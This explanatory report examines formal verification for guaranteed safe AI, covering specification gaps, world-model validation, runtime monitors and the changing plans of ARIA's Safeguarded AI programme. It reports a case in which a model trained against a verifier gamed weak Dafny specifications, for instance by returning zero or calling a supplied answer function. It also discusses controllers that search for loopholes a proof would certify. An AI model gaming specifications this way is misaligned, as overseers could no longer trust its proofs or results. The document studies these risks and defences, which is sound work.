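Experts can also approve a bad specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives an example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A function should list the elements that two arrays share. Its specification, written by GPT-4, requires every element of the result to appear in both arrays and forbids repeats. Expert reviewers labelled this specification "strong", but a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification should also require every shared element to appear in the result.

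Lahiri's method finds such gaps using only inputs with known correct outputs, without a program. For the arrays [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct output is [2, 3]. A specification is sound on this example if it accepts [2, 3]. To measure completeness, the method changes the output and counts how many of the wrong answers the specification rejects. The GPT-4 specification rejects [2, 5] but wrongly accepts [2] and the empty list. Across the whole set, the automated checks found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors. The method's main limitation is that someone has to supply the correct outputs, and the wrong ones have to resemble real mistakes by programmers or AI systems.

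A weak specification does more damage when an AI system is optimising against it. For the thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), Tan trained a model to write Dafny programs by rewarding it when the verifier accepted them. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum. Tan then read some of the programs. One problem asked how to pack cowbells into boxes, but its specification required only that the answer not be negative, so the model's program returned zero. In another, the specification included a function that computed the answer, and the program just called it.

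Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 grade the specifications in a larger collection and kept 1,149 of 2,334 problems. In a training run on these, the reward never rose above 24.7%. The filter also removed easy problems, so weak specifications account for only part of the difference. The result is still a warning for guaranteed safe AI, because a powerful system that searches for actions its specification permits could find the same kind of gap, and a proof would then certify a harmful action.

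### Whether AI reviewers will outperform people

There is a good case for leaving the checking to AI, because people aren't very reliable at it. Automated checks found faults in specifications that experts had labelled. An AI agent found the mistake about widowed taxpayers in the reference tax program. Another produced a counterexample to a theorem in Shum's textbook whose statement omitted an assumption made elsewhere in the book. Brunello and colleagues describe a high rate of ambiguous or wrong translations in part of FOLIO, a benchmark that human experts wrote. These errors had distorted models' measured performance. AI reviewers also don't get tired, and can read a million lines of Lean.

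Patrick Shafto, who runs a programme on AI and mathematics at DARPA, the US military's research agency, expects this work to need far fewer people. His 2026 slides, *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*, list four challenges for large-scale autoformalisation, the first of which is "Is the formalization the same?" He describes all four as ways to minimise human effort.

AI reviewers will probably soon be better than most people at noticing that two written statements differ, and may already be for some kinds of text. But in most of the successes above, there was something definite to check against. The official instructions showed which version of the tax program was right, and Shum could confirm that the textbook theorem needed another assumption. An AI reviewer has much less to check against when the source is vague.

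The kernel lets people accept a safety proof from an untrustworthy AI system, but no comparable program checks that the safety specification means what people intended. If the system that writes the specification might benefit from a loophole, a report from that system or a closely related one that there is no loophole is weak evidence. Better reviewers would be more useful if they had to produce something that people or simple programs can check, such as a counterexample or an input on which two translations disagree.

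### What waiting buys

Waiting would greatly reduce the work of translation. When models translated the 2025 tax forms in one attempt, without feedback from test returns, GPT-5.5 at a medium effort setting produced a program that got 17.5% of the held-out returns right. GPT-6 reached 95%. Progress is uneven, since other recent models did less well: Claude Opus 5.5 reached 52.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 55%. Even so, someone who had spent months translating those forms by hand would now have gained little over someone who waited.

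Models can also generate the checks. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, has a model write several candidate programs and then looks for inputs for which their outputs differ. For a function that finds the shared elements of two lists, the user might have to say whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. The system then discards the programs that don't fit the user's yes-or-no answer. In a study with 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. Better models should produce more revealing questions, so people would have fewer to answer.

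Somebody still has to decide what an ambiguous request means. "Remove duplicates from this list" could mean keeping one copy of each repeated number or removing all copies, and either would be a reasonable program. As Lahiri puts it, there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) proposes that the verifier check the answer and people check the question. It suggests that AI may never be able to take over the second job, because knowing what a human wants may require being human. That seems doubtful, since models already guess what people want quite well. A better reason to leave the job to people is that they have the authority to decide. A model might predict exactly where a biosafety board would draw the line between permitted and forbidden sequences, but the board would still have to adopt that line and take responsibility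 for it.

In some fields, people don't yet know what they would want to formalise. Shafto calls behavioural science "not amenable" because its theory is limited, though he also thinks it offers the biggest potential gain. Better translation won't supply the missing theory, and that gap matters for any safety model that has to cover how people respond to an AI system.

The most useful early work is therefore to collect cases with agreed answers, like those engineers could write for the water tank. Accountants wrote the 51 tax returns for a benchmark published in 2025, and researchers could use them to test GPT-6 a year later. For a DNA synthesis machine, biologists and a biosafety board could assemble sequences with a verdict and a reason for each, including difficult ones such as the virus that harms only wheat. Disagreements about these cases would show where the written rules are unclear.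 The answers also need updating when the rules change. For example, Congress raised the cap on state and local tax deductions from $10,000 to $40,000 for 2025, so some answers that were correct for 2024 are wrong for 2025.

Some cases should stay hidden from the system that writes the formal model. Han and colleagues held back their final test returns because a program can fit the examples it was given without following the rule behind them. A safety board would have to do the same and replace any hidden cases that leak into a later model's training data.

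## Checking that a formal model matches the world

Even if the regulator accepts that the formal definition of "overflow" matches the waterworks' rules, the proof that the tank is safe still assumes that the pump raises the water by at most 8 cm a minute. Someone has to time the pump to check this, because Lean takes the figure as given. The proof will still pass if a contractor has since fitted the faster pump, which raises the water by 25 cm a minute.

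A proof assistant cannot check a model against the world, because it only connects formal statements with other formal statements. An engineer could derive the pump's rate in Lean from a more detailed model of its motor and pipes, but someone would then have to measure the motor and pipes. Krippendorf and colleagues see a role for formal methods in checking the calculations that connect an experiment to the quantity it is meant to measure. Such checks would catch a mistake in the calculations but not a faulty gauge.

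### How errors in the model weaken a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues' bound, (1 − ε)ⁿ, comes from multiplying probabilities. If the model has been right so far, it has at least a 1 − ε chance of being right at the next step, so the chance that it stays right for n steps is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The proof rules out a violation as long as the model is right, so the system is safe with at least that probability. At ε = 0.001, the bound falls to about 37% over a thousand steps, which take less than 17 hours if the tank is read once a minute.

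The bound is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts every error in the model as a disaster. If the pump raises the water by 9 cm in some minute when the model allows at most 8, the model is wrong, but a tank filled to 79 cm still has plenty of room.

In another respect it may be too optimistic. Multiplying the chances of success is valid only if each step's chance of error stays below ε whatever happened at earlier steps. If engineers know only that each step has a one in a thousand chance of error, and not how the errors are related, they have to add the chances of error instead. Over a thousand steps the sum is 100%, so they can't guarantee any chance of success.

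The hardest requirement is knowing ε. If engineers watch 3,000 representative steps and see no errors, they can be 95% confident that ε is below one in a thousand. A year of the tank's operation has 525,600 steps, so a 99% guarantee for the year needs an ε below about one in 52 million. Engineers would need about 300 years of error-free readings to show that with the same confidence by observation alone. A 99% guarantee for any other period would also take about 300 times that period in error-free observation. Three hundred similar tanks could supply the data in one year, but if that year had no drought, the data would provide little evidence of how accurate the model is during droughts.

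Theory is the main way around this. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better understanding of engineering later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. Engineers didn't have to watch thousands of copies of each new bridge, because with a good theory of loads and materials, tests on steel beams count as evidence about a bridge that nobody has built yet. A world model can benefit in the same way if people can test its parts separately.

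### Testing predictions

The most direct check is to fit a model to some of the records and see how well it predicts the rest. The test should cover long periods, because small errors accumulate. A model of the tank that overestimates the town's demand by 0.1 cm a minute looks almost perfect from one reading to the next, but after ten hours without correction its predicted water level is 60 cm too low.

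Bai and Xiong (2026), in *VisualPatchWorld*, found this problem in models written by AI. When a language model wrote a single program and repaired its mistakes, the program often matched individual steps but used the wrong kind of law. They got better results by asking for a family of programs with adjustable constants, fitting the constants to recorded data, and choosing the program with the smallest error over whole runs not used for fitting. On four simulated control tasks, planning with these models scored 91.8% on average, compared with 96.2% for planning with the simulator itself. Adding a tested physics routine, such as one for collisions, helped only if the recordings contained the events it described.

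AI can already do much of this work, including writing rival models, fitting them and finding the experiment for which their predictions differ most. Somebody still has to run the experiment. Robots could run many at once, but cells in a dish would grow no faster, and a model of winter demand would still need data collected over winters.

### Sets of behaviours instead of predictions

Prediction won't work everywhere, so Dalrymple and colleagues would model people using sets of possible behaviours. Each behaviour in a set can involve chance, but nobody has to say how likely one behaviour is compared with another.

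Consider a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian on the pavement. Let T be the shortest time in which the pedestrian could reach the car's path, v the car's speed and a its braking rate. The car needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, and it travels vT before the pedestrian can get in its way. Ignoring the car's length and any delay in braking, it can always either stop or get past if v²/2a is at most vT, which means

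v ≤ 2aT.

If the pedestrian is 2 metres from the car's path and might run at 4 metres a second, T is half a second. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared can then go no faster than 25 km/h. If the set includes only people who walk at up to 2 metres a second, the limit rises to 50 km/h.

The guarantee needs no estimate of how often pedestrians step out, but it depends heavily on which pedestrians the model includes. Children run, so relying on the 50 km/h proof near a school is unsafe. Keeping to 25 km/h would slow traffic on every busy street, and the proof for that speed also fails if a pedestrian runs faster than 4 metres a second. AI could suggest behaviours the modellers forgot and prove safety for each. But someone still has to observe how fast people move and decide how much risk to accept by leaving out rare behaviours.

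### Stated limits and monitoring

A model can also come with a statement of where it applies. The formula ½mv² underestimates kinetic energy by less than 1% at speeds below a tenth of the speed of light, and by about 19% at half the speed of light. A theorem about real energies could therefore assume a speed below a tenth of the speed of light and conclude that the formula is accurate to within 1%. Krippendorf and colleagues remark that physicists seldom write such limits down, and that formalisation would force them to. Dalrymple and colleagues would also put the limits into the safety specification, at least for models based on fundamental physics. The verifier then has to show that the system never leaves the conditions in which the model is accurate.

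AI may soon be very good at deriving limits like these from a deeper theory, but for most of human behaviour there is no deeper theory to derive them from.

Since some limits will be wrong or missing, Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor that compares the running system with its model and switches to a trustworthy backup when the two don't match. For the tank, the backup can shut the valve. A car needs a more elaborate one, because switching off its controller on a motorway would be dangerous.

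A monitor is useful only for errors that become visible before they do harm. If the faster pump starts when the water is at 30 cm and nobody is drawing any, the gauge shows 55 cm at the next reading. The old model allows at most 38 cm, so the monitor shuts the valve with 45 cm to spare. If the water is at 79 cm when the new pump starts, the tank overflows before the next reading.

Short guarantees depend on monitoring too. Hourly guarantees help because engineers can compare the model with the tank every hour and refuse to renew the guarantee if something looks wrong. Splitting a year into hours doesn't improve the bound, since multiplying the hourly probabilities gives the same yearly figure.

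| Method | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction tests | Writing and fitting rival models, choosing experiments | Running the experiments, waiting for seasons and rare events |
| Sets of behaviours | Suggesting behaviours, proving safety for each | Observing people, agreeing on what to leave out |
| Stated limits | Working out where an approximation fails | Measuring conditions where there is no deeper theory |
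| Monitoring | Writing monitors and interpreting their data | Installing sensors, running the system long enough for errors to appear |

### Dickson's case against strong guarantees

These methods all give evidence about a model, but not certainty. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, concludes that strong guarantees about the physical world are out of reach in the near term. His clearest example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that flaws in the lander's own code would not make its software fail. The proof did not cover the descent or a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites figures showing that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to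 40%.

Dickson expects AI to be harder still. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect simulator, someone would have to measure the starting conditions, and Google's map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson also points out that a proof about a DNA synthesis machine covers only the machine's design. A buyer might have to take the actual machine apart to check that it has the same circuits and no hidden additions. People who use a chatbot over the internet can't inspect it at all. He also argues that proofs of physical safety would be so valuable that we would already have some if they were practical.

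The figures about cells and brains count against formal models only if a safety model must predict everything about a body, and neither Ammann's test for viral proteins nor a list of permitted sequences requires that. The lack of existing proofs is also a weaker argument now than it was in 2024, when a long formal proof still took experts years. The points about Mars landers and hidden circuits are as strong as before.

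Omohundro, who co-wrote two of the papers that Dickson criticises, agreed with most of the specific points but not with the conclusion. He replied that nobody has to verify arbitrary machines, because engineers can design new ones whose safety is provable. He also argued that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life, and that each branch of engineering has formal models that experiments have tied to that theory. He was mainly interested in using provably secure software, cryptography and hardware to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI. He expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026, and thought this would make such designs cheap.

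He was right about the provers. His argument from physics is weaker, because we can know the fundamental laws without being able to calculate with them. Engineers measure how water freezes and put the result into a simpler model, rather than deriving it from quantum field theory. Most of the steps between fundamental physics and a working pump involve measurements like this, each with its own limits.

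Omohundro's case is strongest for devices with a narrow job. An engineer who wants to prove that a lock opens only for the right key needs a model of the lock and the attacks it must resist. Proving that a program will never cause harm anywhere would require a model of everything the program might affect, including undiscovered bugs in other people's computers. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, values formal verification as part of a portfolio but criticises papers that claim too much for it.

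### Premature or impossible

Some of Dickson's objections count equally against starting later, though they are often taken as reasons to wait. If no model of a crowd can ever be good enough to support a guarantee, a project that begins in ten years will fail just like one that begins today, and the only benefit of waiting would be the money saved.

His objections about complexity and missing data are mostly about timing, and he usually limits them to the near term. Better simulators and cheaper instruments would weaken them, so starting a detailed model of the human body now is probably premature. But smarter AI doesn't solve the problem of hidden circuits, because it doesn't make a sealed machine easier to trust. That problem requires tamper-proof hardware and inspectors with access, and people could start on both now.

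A formal model will always differ from the world in some way. The same is true of engineers' models of bridges, yet people cross bridges because engineers have made the failure rate very low. Dickson portrays his opponents as promising a failure rate of zero, but Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a proven upper limit on the probability of harm. Such a limit is achievable in principle wherever someone can find good evidence for ε.

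That condition troubled the mathematician Jobst Heitzig. Eight days after Dickson's post appeared, Omohundro (2024), in *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, asked a mailing list which topics he should explain in a planned document. In the last message of the public thread, Heitzig answered that all models are wrong to some extent, so it is "unclear what the seeming 'guarantee' actually guarantees".

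The error bound gives part of an answer. A proof based on an imperfect model guarantees that harm can happen only if one of the model's premises is false. For the tank, an inspector can check the short list of premises, which includes the pump's rate, the time between readings and the delay in the valve. The list is useful even before anyone knows ε, because it shows what to measure. A list of a million premises would be of very little use, because an inspector could not check them all.

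Heitzig also doubted that probabilities suit human behaviour, or unique large-scale events such as existential risks. Nobody can estimate ε from the frequency of something that has never happened. He preferred a worst-case approach such as maximin, choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Sets of behaviours suit this approach because a proof can cover everything in the set without using probabilities. The remaining doubt is whether the set is wide enough. Engineers can make the tank's set very wide without losing much, since shutting the valve is safe whatever the town does. But readers might do so many different things with a chatbot's answer that a worst-case rule would block almost everything.

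### What tests of AI-written world models measure

Several benchmarks test formal models that AI writes. Many use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), in which each action has preconditions that must hold before it and effects that hold after it. For example, a robot that moves coloured rings between pegs might have to be at a ring's peg before it can pick up the ring, and afterwards the ring is in its gripper. A planning program can then search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal.

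Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Text2World*, gave 16 language models written descriptions of 101 such domains and compared the PDDL they wrote with existing files. The best model scored below 60% on preconditions and on effects, on a measure that penalises missing and superfluous items. Most of the errors were missing preconditions or effects. Hu and colleagues also tried a language model as the judge, but its verdicts barely agreed with human annotators' verdicts.

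Results were much better by August 2026. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that writes PDDL, runs a planner on it and revises the files. The test of each model was whether the resulting plan worked in a hidden simulator. The agent solved 89.6% of 106 problems, compared with 45.3% for the best earlier method for writing PDDL and 74.5% for a language model that planned directly, without a formal model. These scores came from an openly available language model, so the best current systems would probably do better.

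Feedback accounted for much of the gain. Without the tools that checked syntax, ran the planner and criticised plans, the agent's success rate fell to 64%. One of these tools was a second AI agent that looked for steps in each plan that made no sense. Removing only that tool cut success on the ring problems from 93% to 40%. The usual mistake was to move a ring with another on top of it, which the written description did not explicitly forbid.

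The benchmark leaves out most of what makes the world difficult. The outcome of every action is certain, and the planner can see everything that matters. Also, a working plan shows only that the model was good enough for that problem, not that all its rules are right.

Other researchers have AI write the model as an ordinary program. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of this work, the main attraction is that people can inspect such a program and replay it exactly. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues tested this approach on three small invented worlds, including a hospital queue and a software team's backlog. The programs were exactly right in all 24 runs of 20 steps. A language model that predicted one step at a time never completed a run without error, and on average made its first mistake after about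 two steps.

In that paper, "verified" means only that a program runs, respects certain declared rules and passes some test cases. When a weak language model wrote the programs, all of them passed the checks, although none reproduced every branch of the true rules. *Agent2World* (2025) reports prediction accuracy of about 91% for several methods in simulated control tasks with discrete states, and lower accuracy in continuous ones. It also finds that methods with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in how useful their models are for planning.

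### A model that passes every test and still loses

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows how this can happen. Language models wrote the rules of a small board game as a program, and a planner used the program to choose moves. If play reached the move limit, the player with more material won. This tiebreak decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players.

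A program without the tiebreak rule could match the real game on every move in a sample of random games. It was also correct for more than 98% of the positions the planner considered. But the planner that used it won 40.4% of its games, compared with 49.5% for a planner that used the true rules.

Aguilar Martín gives a formula for the expected harm:

danger = play cost × (1 − rarity)ᴺ.

The play cost is how much the missing rule worsens play, here 9.1 percentage points. Rarity is the chance that a random game triggers the rule, and N is the number of games in the test. At a rarity of 2.5%, a test with 20 games misses the rule 60% of the time, and one with 200 games misses it less than 1% of the time. A test with 1,000 games would miss a rule that comes up once in 10,000 random games about 90% of the time.

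Showing the language models more examples didn't help. They could turn a written rule into code, but they never worked out the missing rule from games in which it mattered. Choosing the test games differently did help. For another game, an incorrect program passed all 8,156 checks drawn from 2,000 random games, then lost every real game. Replacing just one of the random games with one played by a competent planner exposed the error.

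This matters for safety because an AI controller is also a planner. Like random games, ordinary records of a power grid show its usual states, but a controller looking for cheaper ways to run the grid may steer it into states that operators have always avoided. Some validation therefore has to wait until the controller exists, and a low error rate in ordinary operation is a poor estimate of ε for a system that searches for unusual actions.

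### Benchmarks for models of people

Models of human behaviour have even weaker tests. According to *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026), most simulations in which language models play people have not been calibrated against observed behaviour. *Separating Diagnosis from Control* (2026) calls the methods for evaluating such simulations underdeveloped. The benchmark in *SocioVerse2* (2026) has ten tasks, such as simulating the spread of a rumour, but its correct answers come from an older kind of simulation whose agents follow fixed rules. An AI simulation could therefore score well by reproducing the older simulation's mistakes.

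*The Epi-LLM Framework* (2026) comes closer to a real test. It gave AI agents attitudes taken from survey answers, simulated an epidemic, and compared the agents' decisions with those of people who had played a smartphone game about an outbreak. The comparison still can't show how people would behave if they might really fall ill.

The planning and programming benchmarks have a similar gap. Their correct answers come from files, simulators or games that people had already written, so a perfect score would show that AI can recover known rules, but not that it can tell when those rules are wrong about a real pump.

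### Whether this part will lag without early benchmarks

AI has improved fastest where a machine can score each attempt, as Lean does with proofs. Krippendorf and colleagues contrast this with physics, where human experts usually have to judge whether a proposal is sound and can't keep up with the number of claims that AI now generates. If the pattern continues, a project that waits may be able to get proofs and translations with almost no effort but be little better at checking whether its models are true. This would be a reason to build benchmarks early, even if machines will later write every model.

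Protein structure is a good precedent. Laboratories have deposited measured structures in the Protein Data Bank since 1971. Since 1994, teams in the CASP contest have tried to predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 measured structures, and in 2020 it came close to laboratory accuracy on most of the contest's targets. Most methods from the early contests are now obsolete, but AlphaFold depended on the data, and the contest made its success easy to recognise.

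There are good objections to the general argument. AI companies have spent heavily on mathematics and programming for commercial reasons, so automatic feedback may explain only part of the progress there. Skills also carry over between fields, since the model that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem was general-purpose. And AI will make benchmarks cheaper to build. Agents could soon turn old maintenance logs and hospital records into thousands of test questions, so paying people to write many of them now is wasteful.

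But agents can do that only if the records exist. Once a water main has burst, nobody can measure what the pressure was beforehand. The measurements for a benchmark, especially those of rare failures and near misses, therefore often have to be made at the time, though the software can be written later. Collecting these measurements now would be worthwhile whichever language the eventual models use.

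A benchmark for waterworks could start with a year of readings from 20 real tanks, including some where a pump was replaced or a pipe burst. An AI system would get the manuals and the first six months of readings, and would write a formal model giving the range of levels each tank could reach. The benchmark would then check whether the real water levels stayed within that range for the second six months. A model that allowed every level from empty to overflowing would never be wrong, so the score would also have to reward narrow ranges. The operators would need to keep the later readings secret and add new ones each year as pumps wear out and the town grows.

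## How the UK's Safeguarded AI programme changed its plan

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. David Dalrymple, who designed the programme, argued in 2023 for starting on world models straight away. In 2025 he cancelled an £18 million part of the programme because he expected frontier AI companies to develop most of the same abilities anyway.

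### The plan in 2024

In his original programme thesis, Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the real-world consequences of another AI agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed limits. The programme had three parts, each meant to answer a different objection.

Some sceptics thought nobody could write a formal definition of real-world safety. ARIA therefore planned to pay for tools that let experts who aren't mathematicians write models of their own fields and connect those models to each other. A model of an epidemic, for example, should connect to a model of the power grid, because a lockdown changes the demand for electricity.

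Others thought AI systems with safety proofs could never compete with those without. ARIA planned to give one non-profit £18 million to adapt frontier models for three jobs: helping experts write models, searching for proofs, and training controllers that are easy to verify. The controllers would have to beat uncertified ones on performance and resilience, at least in simulation. To answer the objection that nobody would use such systems, the third part would fund applications such as balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and running clinical trials.

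Dalrymple had already taken the bitter lesson into account, quoting Sutton's essay as a reason not to fix in advance a list of the kinds of things that exist in the world. People would build only a framework for writing such lists. Differential equations are one such framework, since they describe how quantities change without specifying which quantities exist. AI "copilots" of roughly human ability would then help experts write the models. So even in 2024 ARIA did not intend people to write large models by hand, and the question in 2025 was who would pay to develop the AI that helped them.

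The plan also had a political purpose: Dalrymple hoped a successful demonstration would persuade governments and companies to agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. He thought people expected this approach to take 30 years of research and to provide only 3% of the economic value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. With those expectations, nobody would want an agreement. In his simplified game-theoretic model, if the programme could change the expected figures to 13 years and 6%, it would be rational for each side to agree as long as the others did.

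### Cancelling the machine-learning part

ARIA decided to select the non-profit in two phases. It first funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. It was advertising the second phase by June 2025, according to DevelopmentAid's grants listing *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025).

Shortly before applications were due to close, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the teams. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible but quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved the decision on a call.

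Dalrymple explained the decision in an interview that ARIA published on 28 November 2025. He said every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. He also cited estimates of AI models' time horizons by METR, a nonprofit. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's estimates had exceeded his expectations for four or five models in a row, so he no longer thought a dedicated team would add much.

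The bitter lesson fits this decision well. The non-profit would have spent its money adapting general models to one kind of work, and a new general model might have overtaken the adapted ones within months. The non-profit would also have had only about two years before the programme ended.

ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools, which it now wanted people to use for much more than controlling physical systems. The uses Dalrymple listed included checking software and hardware, auditing groups of AI agents, and organising less formal knowledge.

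| Part | Plan in 2024 | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A language, a platform and a proof checker for models of physical systems | A wider range of uses, with the £18 million added |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit | Cancelled |
| Applications | Energy, supply chains, clinical trials, telecommunications | Existing projects finish, and new money goes to cybersecurity first |

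### Tools as training tasks

Dalrymple also expected the tools to improve the AI that would use them. AI companies want new and difficult tasks for training their models, and ARIA would release its toolkit as open source with examples they could use, such as verifying a firewall or a cryptographic protocol. A model that learns to program by passing tests can learn to pass them without solving the problem, but a proof is harder to fake because it has to cover every case. If this training made models better at using ARIA's tools, the tools would be more valuable when companies released those models.

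This is a good reason to build tools before AI can use them well, because early examples in a new formal language could help models just as Mathlib helped them with Lean. But the tasks need strong specifications, since a model in training can exploit weak ones, as Tan's model did in Dafny. ARIA's plan also depends on AI companies choosing its tasks even though they could write their own in Lean.

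### Why software came first

In early 2026 ARIA also cancelled its planned second round of funding for applications in the physical world and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA said it had thought companies might not make dangerous dual-use AI openly available, but that events had proved this wrong. A gatekeeper can restrict only the AI system behind it, so it does not protect against an attacker who can use a capable model without one. ARIA decided to make the attackers' targets harder to break into.

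Another reason Dalrymple had given in the interview was that if AI was going to change society sooner than he had expected, the programme needed to have an effect sooner, and feedback is much faster in information technology. A team can attack a new firewall as soon as it is finished, but an improved way of running clinical trials might take years to show results.

Software is also easier to model. In its May 2026 call for proposals, ARIA argues that attacks carried out purely by sending data to a machine must exploit behaviour the designers did not intend. Since people wrote the program and designed the processor, they can in principle describe everything the two can do together. A proof that the program does only what was intended would therefore rule out these attacks.

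That argument leaves out phishing, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels (such as a chip's power use). ARIA cites estimates that purely technical attacks account for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect software would leave most of the damage. Saxe (2026) adds, in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, that specifications never fully state what people want a program to do, and that modern programs often depend on other organisations' systems, whose code outsiders can't see. ARIA's case is therefore strongest for self-contained components with a clear purpose, such as a firewall between a water plant and the internet.

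Even software needs some early work on definitions. ARIA points out that the only official description of a processor's instructions is typically a prose document hundreds of pages long, and that people may discover an ambiguity only when two chips behave differently. Somebody has to write a formal version before an AI system can prove what a compiled program will do.

ARIA could also point to the success of DARPA's HACMS programme, which built formally verified software for vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, from 2012 to 2017. Expert attackers could not break the software. One of the verified components was seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive around the time of the change of plan.

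The problem was the amount of labour that verification takes. ARIA says verifying 9,300 lines of seL4 code took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person-year. At that rate, a program with a million lines would take nearly 3,000 person-years, and ARIA says the effort has historically scaled poorly with size. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

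Most of this effort went into proofs, so making proofs much easier to produce helps software a lot. It would help less with a model of a power grid, where people also have to take measurements and decide what to include.

There were already signs that AI could do the proving. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications in which ordinary language models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in a verifier for the language Rust and 27% in Lean. Ammann's letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) describes how researchers at the Lean FRO used a general-purpose AI system to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and to prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. The theorem is useful for a program already known to compress files, but it would also be true of a program that left every file unchanged.

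### The 2026 thesis

Nora Ammann took over as programme director, with Dalrymple staying on as an adviser, and published a new thesis in May 2026. Besides a common modelling language, she is betting on new infrastructure for AI agents. One idea is a database that checks proofs whenever an agent adds something and rejects any theorem without a valid proof. It wouldn't recheck everything else each time, so many agents could work at once.

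Ammann also wants the database to store certificates for systems that are too complicated for an ordinary proof, such as a power grid run by a neural network. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state x of the system a number V(x) that is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else. If V always falls until the system reaches the desired state, the system can't drift away from it, just as a marble that keeps losing height can't climb out of a bowl.

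For a large grid, nobody could write such a function by hand. Engineers can instead train a second neural network to calculate V, then have a program check that V falls from every state in the region they care about. Finding V may take a lot of computing, but checking it takes far less. The check still relies on the equations for the grid being right.

To help people supervise all this, Ammann wants tools that draw attention to hidden assumptions and odd cases, and that help people express requirements they have never written down. If the tools work, a small team could direct and audit a much larger group of agents. A regulator who receives a proof from a manufacturer also needs a way to check that it applies to the machine being sold, preferably without seeing the manufacturer's secrets.

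Ammann postpones most work on the physical world. She wants to extend the methods from ordinary programs to software that runs on many computers at once, then to hardware, and eventually to energy, transport and medical devices. Scientific models of epidemics, the climate and the economy are another possible direction, though she suggests the aim there may have to change from proving a model correct to proving it consistent. Consistency is a much weaker guarantee, because a consistent model of an epidemic can still predict far too few cases.

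Ammann gives no dates for these steps and is unsure how quickly AI will make them possible. ARIA might open another call for applications in 2027. She also asks whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. This matters because, although the kernel removes the need to trust an AI system's proofs, people still rely on AI for help with much else. Another open question is who will maintain the tools after the programme ends.

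### The cybersecurity projects

ARIA offered £20 million in May 2026, expecting to fund three to six teams and a separate group of attackers to test their work. It has since announced eight projects totalling £22 million. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents.

The call divides the work into eight-week sprints. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, attackers spend a week trying to break it, and the team spends the last week studying the results and choosing its next target. The sprints include attackers because a proof can be valid even if the specification leaves out a real threat. Changing targets frequently reduces the risk of spending a year on something a new AI model could do in a day.

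Teams will probably spend much of the money on AI rather than people. ARIA expected most teams to have two to four members and to budget up to £200,000 per sprint for computing. About eight sprints fit between September 2026 and the end of November 2027, so a team could spend up to £1.6 million on computing, around half of a typical grant of £2.5–3.5 million.

ARIA's programme page listed no results from these projects in early December 2026, but a team that started on 1 September would have finished only one sprint by then.

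### How Dalrymple's forecast has held up

Other organisations had results sooner. In October 2026, Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The proofs cover the compiled code, which is what a processor runs. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* that they came to 180 million lines, nearly 14 times the length of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

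A month later, *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quoted a report that Google DeepMind, in a four-week project, had used AI to prove several of the main guarantees of Signal, a protocol that encrypts messages. The researchers also ran their system on old versions of the protocol with known flaws, and it found the flaws. This is good evidence that the specifications were strong enough to exclude at least those mistakes.

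Dalrymple was therefore right that AI companies would soon offer AI that could prove things about software. But the non-profit was also supposed to help experts write excellent models of complicated physical systems, and to train controllers that could outperform uncertified ones. Proofs about code and encryption are much weaker evidence that AI can now do either of these.

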